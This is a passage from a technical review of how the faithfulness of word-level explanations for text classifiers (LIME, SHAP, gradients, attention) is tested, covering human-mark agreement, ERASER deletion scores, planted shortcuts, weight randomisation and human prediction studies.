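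*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) tests text classifiers and finds no consistent relation between agreement with human marks and a measure of faithfulness based on circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a computation. RoBERTa models had some of the best agreement scores but often did poorly on the circuit measure, while several BERT models showed the opposite pattern.

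### Human marks as ground truth in *LIME-LLM*

Researchers still treat agreement with human marks as faithfulness. *LIME-LLM* (January 2026) replaces LIME's random deletions with 20 fluent variants of each text, written by the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half are intended to keep the label and half to change it. A linear model fitted to the classifier's outputs then gives the weights. The abstract describes human marks as ground truth and reports significant improvements in "local explanation fidelity", another term for faithfulness.

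The test used a BERT classifier and 150 texts, 50 from each of three datasets. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random rankings score 0.5. The last row is calculated from the first, since reversing a ranking turns a score of s into 1 − s.

| | Film reviews | Hate speech | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
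| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |
| LIME with its ranking reversed | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.745 |

LIME-LLM scores 34% to 135% higher than LIME, but LIME scores far below chance on two datasets, and reversing its ranking would make it beat LIME-LLM on both. The paper attributes LIME's poor performance to its broken sentences. However, noise from broken sentences would normally pull a score towards 0.5, which is chance, and LIME's score of 0.255 means that it ranked the marked words systematically low.

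One possible cause is that the software explains class 1 by default. In the usual numbering of the grammar dataset, class 1 is "acceptable", but the test used only unacceptable sentences, so every weight would have the wrong sign. In the usual numbering of the hate speech dataset, class 1 is "normal", and the test excluded normal texts. In the film reviews, class 1 is "positive", so the signs would be wrong for only half of the texts and the average would be close to 0.5, which matches the reported score. This is a conjecture, but it fits all three scores.

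The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. A version of the running example with one word missing would get a closeness weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁹ at a width of 0.75, compared with 0.98 at 25.

When human marks are the standard, a low score can come from a wrong setting, a poor explanation method or a classifier that uses unexpected words, and the score doesn't show which. The paper tests only texts that BERT classified correctly, to explain the model's "valid decision logic". But a correct classification doesn't show that the logic was valid, as the newsgroup classifier demonstrated.

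The comparison also gives LIME-LLM information that LIME lacks. Its developers used examples with marked words to refine the task descriptions in its prompt. In half of the variants, the procedure preferentially replaces words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. Claude can identify the words people regard as evidence for sentiment or hate speech, and this ability could influence the variants and therefore the weights. That influence would raise agreement with human marks whether or not BERT relied on those words, as the fixed word list does in the counterexample.

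The marks may not be purely human. According to the main text, people annotated the film reviews and the ungrammatical sentences, but according to an appendix, a language model generated the marks and two people verified them. If the appendix is right, the standard for these two datasets partly reflects what a language model marked as evidence, and the method under test also relies on a language model.

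The limitations section describes the aim differently from the abstract. There, the aim is to assess "semantic alignment with human rationales", in contrast to work that measures faithfulness by changing the model's input. That is a fair description of the experiment. LIME-LLM's rankings agreed with the human marks better than LIME's did at the settings used, but the experiment did not test whether they describe BERT more accurately.

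## Testing faithfulness directly

Human marks don't depend on the classifier being explained, so a test of faithfulness has to involve the classifier. Researchers can delete the listed words and query the classifier again, train a classifier on data with a planted shortcut, replace its weights with random numbers, or have people predict its output from the explanation. Any of these tests could expose the earlier counterexample, which returns the fixed list "alone lonely" for every classifier.

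### Deleting the listed words

If a classifier relied on certain words, the probability of its chosen label should fall when those words are missing and hold up when only they remain. DeYoung and colleagues measure both effects in *ERASER*. With m(x) for that probability on the full text x, and r for the listed words,

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high score means the words do not suffice.

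Suppose a newly trained classifier gives the running example a loneliness probability of 0.92, and LIME again lists lonely, alone, friends, feel and i. Removing these words leaves "my are out tonight and and again" and lowers the probability to 0.35. Keeping only these words leaves "friends i feel alone lonely", with a probability of 0.88.

comprehensiveness = 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57

sufficiency = 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04

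These numbers mean little on their own because removing any five words from a twelve-word post is likely to lower the probability somewhat. For comparison, the table adds made-up results for the cue and for random words.

| Words tested | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME's five words | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
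| the cue, "feel alone and lonely" | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| five random words (average) | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.34 |

LIME's list scores 0.39 higher than random words on comprehensiveness. It also scores higher than the cue, but the list is one word longer. If LIME's four highest-weighted words have a comprehensiveness of 0.50, they do about as well as the cue.

A researcher can calculate the random baseline for this post exactly, because there are only 792 ways to choose five of its twelve words. There are about 347 million ways to choose five words from a 135-word post, so the researcher has to estimate the baseline from a random sample of those choices.

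A single value of k ignores how LIME ranks the words within the top k, so DeYoung and colleagues also average the fall in probability over several values. Suppose deleting LIME's words one after another, in order of weight, lowers the probability by a running total of 0.11, 0.32, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.57. The average is 0.38. In the reverse order, starting with "i", the totals might be 0.02, 0.06, 0.13, 0.35 and 0.57, which average 0.23. The final total is the same, but the average is higher when the most influential words are deleted first.

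In *ERASER*, the steps are the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. In a post of 135 words, the last step removes about 67 of them, so the average also depends on words that would never appear in a list of the top five or ten.

### LIME's results on deletion tests

DeYoung and colleagues compared LIME with attention weights and a gradient method in 2019. LIME had the best comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency on six of seven datasets. The table shows the five datasets where the classifier used BERT. Agreement is the area under the precision-recall curve, measured against human marks.

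| Dataset | Agreement, attention | Agreement, LIME | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| fact checking | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| reading comprehension | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| commonsense questions | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
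| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

On all five datasets, deleting LIME's words lowered the probability more than deleting the words with the most attention did, but attention agreed better with people on three of them. On the commonsense questions, LIME's agreement with people was below chance, but its comprehensiveness was three times the random score. A researcher with only the agreement scores would have chosen attention for film reviews and missed that LIME's words mattered more to the classifier.

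In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) tested LIME on a logistic regression, for which each word's true contribution is known. Nguyen deleted words in order of importance until the decision changed and recorded the share deleted. A lower share means a better ranking.

| Order of deletion | Film reviews | Newsgroup messages |
|---|---|---|
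| random | 65.9% | 86.2% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 17.5% | 43.9% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 4.7% | 19.0% |
| true contributions | 4.5% | 16.0% |

The deletion test correctly ranks the true contributions first on both datasets, and LIME approaches them as the number of samples grows. In the crisis study, by contrast, ROUGE ranked LIME above a logistic regression's own coefficients.

Another advantage of Nguyen's measure is that it needs only the predicted label, so researchers can use it on commercial language models that return a label without a probability.

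### Confidence and redundant evidence

Deletion scores also depend on how confident the classifier is. Nguyen tested a neural network on film reviews and averaged the falls in probability over the first ten deleted words. For LIME with 5,000 samples, the rank correlation between this average and the network's confidence was −0.87. When the network's confidence is very high, a few deletions barely lower the probability, even if they remove the right words. Two classifiers with different confidence can therefore get different scores for equally good explanations. Sun cites work from 2025 that rescales the average so that researchers can compare models.

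Redundant evidence causes a different error, which *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with a simple rule. Suppose a classifier predicts loneliness whenever a post contains "alone" or "lonely". The post in the running example contains both, so deleting just one doesn't change the prediction. Each word therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, although they are the only words the classifier uses. Deleting both changes the prediction, but an average over k still includes the 0 from the first step.

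### Texts unlike any in the training data

The classifier's training data contained no posts like "my are out tonight and and again". Researchers have long worried that its predicted probability may fall because the text is strange, not because evidence is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, put the objection differently. They argue that, for one fixed model, removing the words must have caused the fall, since nothing else changed. But the model can't have learned how to treat a kind of text that its training data never contained, so its response depends partly on the random starting weights and on settings that the developers chose. People who read a comprehensiveness score expect it to reflect what the model learned.

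Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with BERT's mask symbol and records how the model's output changes. The symbol never appeared in this training, so the output for it is more or less arbitrary, but every explanation depends on that output.

The method of removing words matters too. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words in five ways and measured how much the models' accuracy fell. Hiding words from BERT's attention or replacing them with the mask symbol reduced accuracy the least. Cutting words out of the text, as LIME does by default, lowered one model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than hiding them did.

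As a remedy, they also trained models on cut texts. For every training text, they added a copy that had the same label but kept only 5% to 50% of the words, chosen at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on cut texts and 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary ones.

LIME's comprehensiveness then fell on all five datasets in Hase and colleagues' main comparison, by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. On a set of yes-no questions, it went from 52 to 36. They conclude that unfamiliar texts can strongly distort the scores. But the scores may also have fallen because a model that has learned to classify texts from scattered remnants makes better use of whatever is left, so deleting a few words should hurt it less even if the earlier scores were sound. The retrained model is also different from the one the researcher set out to explain.

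For their toolkit, Dhaini and colleagues chose a milder test than removing words completely. It blanks out a random share of the numbers that represent each word inside the model, with the amount depending on the word's importance. They cite evidence that this measures faithfulness more accurately.

### Whether deletion tests favour LIME

A deletion test checks LIME's weights in much the same way that LIME finds them, by deleting words. This gives LIME an advantage over attention weights and gradients, which researchers obtain without deleting anything, and probably explains part of LIME's lead in *ERASER*.

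The advantage is limited, because LIME fits an average over many random deletions and doesn't search for the set of words with the best score. Hase and colleagues compared it with a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Each method could query the model about 1,000 times per text. The random search had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. On SNLI, the dataset underlying e-SNLI, LIME scored 20.0 and the random search −1.5 on a scale of 100, where lower is better. LIME did better on comprehensiveness in seven of the ten comparisons. The random search's lead on sufficiency isn't independent evidence that its explanations are better, because it chooses words to maximise that score.

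More seriously, LIME and the test can share an error. Suppose a classifier treats any post without the word "i" as an advertisement and gives it a low loneliness probability. Real posts nearly always contain "i", so this rule has almost no effect in use. LIME would still give "i" a large weight, and deleting "i" would confirm that weight. Both results correctly describe how the classifier responds to cut texts, but they would mislead someone who wants to know how it tells lonely posts from other real posts.

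### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much deletion scores can depend on behaviour that never matters when the model is used. Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure loses its value once people start to optimise it.

They wrapped a classifier in a program that first predicts whether its input is a full text, an explanation on its own, or a text with its explanation removed. Full texts go to the original classifier, so its predictions stay the same. For the label in question, the program returns a probability of 1 for explanations and 0 for texts with the explanation removed. They trained a separate BERT model to identify the type of input, which is easy because cut texts look so different from whole ones.

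| Words tested | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | With the wrapper | Comprehensiveness, yes-no questions | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

On film reviews, random words with the wrapper score far higher than LIME's words without it. The classifier's F1 is 92.4 in every case.

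Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency also has a maximum of 1, because if the classifier gives the full text a probability of c, comprehensiveness can't exceed c and sufficiency can't be lower than c − 1. In the invented example, the difference is 0.57 − 0.04 = 0.53. For LIME on the yes-no questions, the wrapper raised the difference from 0.16 to 1.00.

Hsia and colleagues stress that the explanations of ordinary texts stay the same too. This is less certain for LIME than for attention, because LIME's samples are texts with words removed, and the program might misclassify some of them as the kinds of text it is meant to detect.

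No ordinary classifier contains such a wrapper, but researchers have begun to train models on such scores. Atanasova (2022), in *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text*, describes a system that selects sentences as an explanation, masks the others, and uses faithfulness as an additional training signal. A model trained this way could learn to respond to masked text in whatever way raises the score. Deletion scores are safest for comparing explanation methods on one classifier that nobody has optimised for them, and much less reliable for comparing classifiers.

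### Planting a shortcut

A researcher can avoid cut texts by establishing in advance what the classifier relies on. This is worth the effort because explanation methods can contradict each other completely. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show a film review sentence in which one method ranks "eastwood" as the most important word and LIME ranks it as the least important. Nobody can tell which method is right without knowing what the model used.

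Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in three collections of texts. They copied existing texts, inserted artificial words at random positions in the copies, and set each copy's label according to one of three kinds of rule about these words. The copies made each training set 20% larger.

- One word decides the label. The word #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- One word decides the label, but only if a second artificial word is also in the text.
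- The order decides the label. If #0 comes before #1, the label is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted words, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, which is chance. The planted words must therefore have decided the predictions, and a faithful explanation should rank them first. They scored each explanation by precision, the share of its top one or two words that were planted.

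| Texts | Method | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short review sentences | LIME, 100 samples | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| | LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| | gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| full film reviews | LIME, 100 samples | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| | LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Wikipedia comments | LIME, 100 samples | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
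| | LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| | gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These results are for BERT. Randomly chosen words would score about 0.05 to 0.10 on the short sentences and 0.01 or less on the full reviews. With enough samples, LIME finds a single planted word almost every time, but it often misses one when two words matter together. A precision of 0.59 is not much better than LIME would get by finding exactly one of the two words in every text.

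The gradient method, which uses the length of each word's gradient, did better than LIME on every two-word rule. On a recurrent network, LIME did better, scoring 0.66 to 0.85 on those rules while the gradient method scored only about 0.5. The test therefore gives no general ranking of explanation methods, even for the same texts and rules.

For the results in the table, LIME replaced hidden words with an "unknown word" symbol. Deleting the words instead, which is the lime package's default, gave lower precision on average, so users who keep the default can expect somewhat worse results. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

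Even a perfect score wouldn't mean that LIME had explained the rule. For an ordered pair, the word list would contain #0 and #1 but wouldn't show that their order decides the label.

### Making the shortcut unavoidable

Zhou and colleagues point out that in some earlier tests, a text may contain both a shortcut and ordinary evidence. The model may use either, so an explanation that leaves out the shortcut might be right. They therefore keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the original content carries no information about the label. They then change the inputs in a way that reveals the new label. A model that ignores the change has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), so a model with 95% accuracy must be using it. With r = 0.5 and 200 test items, the probability of reaching 95% by luck is below 10⁻⁴³.

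They tested LIME only on images. They trained 100 networks to tell pairs of similar bird species apart, and revealed the labels by blurring, watermarking or otherwise changing part of the picture. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so nearly all of the attribution for them should fall on the changed region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, putting 69% of its attribution inside changed regions that covered 40% of the picture. Random attribution would put 40% there.

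The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence determined the label. Zhou and colleagues explain that LIME can hide a watermark but can't create one. LIME has the same limitation with text. A classifier may label a post as showing no loneliness because words like "lonely" are missing, but LIME only deletes words that are there, so its word list can't show this reason.

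For text, they tested attention and models that select words before classifying. In 12,000 beer reviews, they replaced every "a", "an" and "the" with "the" if the review's new label was positive and with "a" if it was negative. The network with attention was more than 97% accurate, so it must have relied on these articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. No annotator would mark "the" as evidence, just as none would mark "again" in the earlier counterexample.

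### From planted shortcuts to natural data

Planted words are easier to find than natural evidence because they are perfectly reliable, occur nowhere else in the language, and have no substitute in the text. A lonely post usually contains several weak signs of loneliness, which the classifier may combine. Bastings and colleagues found that perfect precision on single words did not carry over to pairs, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a longer passage, such as a description of a New Year's Eve spent alone.

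Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite work in which BERT made little use of the rest of a film review when it contained a rating such as "7 / 10". Such a rating also consists of several words whose order matters, so the results for ordered pairs are the most relevant to it.

Failure on planted features is better evidence of how LIME will handle natural ones than success is. If LIME misses a planted pair in a third of cases on a classifier, a researcher has good reason to doubt that it would find a natural pair there. Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before any real analysis. For a study of loneliness, this would mean planting a shortcut in the posts, training the same kind of classifier on them, and checking that LIME finds the shortcut with the settings the study will use.

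### Randomising the weights

Zhou and colleagues mention another check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018 for explanations of image classifiers. The researcher explains a prediction, replaces the model's weights with random numbers, which erases everything the model has learned, and then explains the output for the same input again. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the model learned, however sensible it looks. A variant of the check trains the model on shuffled labels.

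The fixed word list fails this test because it returns "alone lonely" both times. LIME should pass almost automatically, since it uses only the classifier's outputs, which change with the weights. The earlier result with an untrained BERT, where LIME's agreement with people fell to chance, is consistent with this.

Passing this test therefore shows little about LIME, because an upside-down ranking, with the least influential words first, would change just as much when the classifier's weights change. The comparison also needs a baseline. A classifier with random weights may return nearly the same probability for every sample, so all of LIME's weights are close to 0 and the top five words depend on which samples LIME drew. A researcher should first run LIME twice on the trained classifier with different seeds, and count only change beyond the difference between those two runs as an effect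 of the classifier's weights.

### Having people predict the output

If an explanation describes how a classifier works, a reader should be able to use it to predict the classifier's output. Nguyen showed crowdworkers film reviews and newsgroup messages with ten or twenty words highlighted and asked them to guess a neural network's output, whether or not that output was correct. Five people judged each text, and the sample deliberately included many texts that the network had misclassified.

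| Highlighted words | Correct guesses, newsgroup messages | Correct guesses, film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| random | 61.6% | 52.2% |
| LIME, 500 samples | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| LIME, 5,000 samples | 76.1% | 85.1% |
| deleting one word at a time | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| gradient | 79.0% | 85.1% |

Misclassified texts are the most informative, because participants can't predict the network's output just by judging the text themselves. With ten random words highlighted, they correctly guessed the output for 65% of the positive reviews that the network classified correctly, but only 36% of those it misclassified as negative. With LIME's words highlighted, the shares were 90% and 75%.

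People can fail at this task even if the explanation is faithful. The network misclassified one message from the atheism group as being about Christianity. The highlighted words included "thank", "mail" and "seminary", which were all more common in the Christianity group. The participants didn't know this and guessed atheism, because the rest of the message suggested it. The same explanation scored well on a deletion test.

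In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed three tasks for different uses of explanations and tested nine methods on them, including LIME.

| Task | What participants see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a text with the words highlighted for a good and a poor classifier, which give it the same label | which classifier is more reasonable |
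| 2 | only the listed words, for a confident prediction | which label the text has |
| 3 | words for and against an uncertain prediction, and its probability | which label is correct |

A method gains 1 point for a confident right answer and loses 1 point for a confident wrong one. Unsure answers count for half as much. In task 2, an answer is right if it matches the classifier's label, even if that label is wrong. The methods differed in how well they served each purpose.

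Only some of these tasks are relevant to faithfulness. In task 2, a list of words typical of the correct label would do well on every correctly classified text, even if the list had no connection to the classifier. It would fail on misclassified texts, so researchers need to report results for these separately. Task 3 measures whether explanations help people find the correct label, which is useful to know but doesn't depend on how the classifier works. Task 1 is closest to the newsgroup case, in which a person spotted a bad classifier from LIME's list.

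People can also guess a model's output from an explanation without learning why the model produced it. Hsia and colleagues describe explanations that are just a full stop for a positive prediction and a comma for a negative one. Anyone who knows this code can name the output every time. Asking people to predict the output for a text whose explanation they have not seen would prevent this. Sun, citing Hase and Bansal (2020), counts predicting a model's behaviour among the stronger tests of whether explanations are useful.

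There is a mathematical reason to expect such predictions to be difficult. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that two models can have the same attribution for an input but respond completely differently when the input changes. The theorem covers methods whose weights add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. LIME's weights only approximate the output, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but a list of five words contains even less information than a full set of weights.

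### How far the tests agree

The tests give consistent results when explanations differ greatly. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words with random ones, the average fall in probability shrank from 0.26 to 0.04, and correct guesses for correctly classified positive reviews fell from 94% to 74%.

The deletion score is a less reliable guide to smaller differences. Across the film reviews, the rank correlation between the deletion score and the share of correct guesses was about 0.15 for correctly classified texts and 0.29 to 0.37 for misclassified ones. For one group of newsgroup messages, it was −0.16. Most of these correlations are weak, although Nguyen calls them moderate.

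The studies also disagree about whether LIME or a gradient method is better.

| Test | Classifier | Better method |
|---|---|---|
| deletion, DeYoung and colleagues | BERT with a recurrent layer | LIME |
| deletion, Nguyen | simple neural network | gradient, by a little |
| planted pairs, Bastings and colleagues | BERT | gradient |
| planted pairs, Bastings and colleagues | recurrent network | LIME |
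| human prediction, Nguyen | simple neural network | gradient on newsgroup messages, equal on film reviews |

These results don't strictly contradict each other, because the classifiers and the versions of the gradient method differ. When Bastings and colleagues changed the version by averaging the values in each word's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length, precision on BERT fell from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. A claim such as "gradients are more faithful than LIME" is therefore too vague to be true or false.

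Recent work finds the same lack of agreement between faithfulness and human marks. In the 2025 film review test by Dhaini and colleagues, different methods ranked first for faithfulness and for agreement with human marks. Sun's thesis of July 2026 compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and pairs of passages. Pairs of passages did best on most properties, but for them, better comprehensiveness went with lower agreement with human marks.

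Sun also examined language models that answer from a document they are given. Highlighted words could score well on faithfulness but still be a poor guide to whether the model had used the document. A good deletion score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader can answer a specific question about the model from the highlighted words.

Language models can classify a text and write out their reasons, and these written explanations need other tests. One that Sun describes inserts a word into the text and, if the label changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. For example, if adding "again" to a post changes its label from "not lonely" to "lonely", a faithful explanation should mention "again". Another test erases the knowledge behind one step of the written reasoning from the model's weights and checks whether the answer changes. Sun cites a 2026 study in which erasing irrelevant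 or shuffled content also changed the scores substantially. As with deleting words, the intervention itself may affect the result.

To find out whether such tests measure the same thing, Sun and colleagues trained language models to do better on one test and then applied the others. Tests that alter the written reasoning and tests that alter the weights were related, but gains did not carry over equally in both directions. Even among tests that alter the reasoning, gains on one did not consistently extend to the others. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use several. The experiments concern written reasoning, so they don't establish how well LIME would explain a language model's classifications, but they make it harder to treat any single score, including comprehensiveness, as a general measure of faithfulness.
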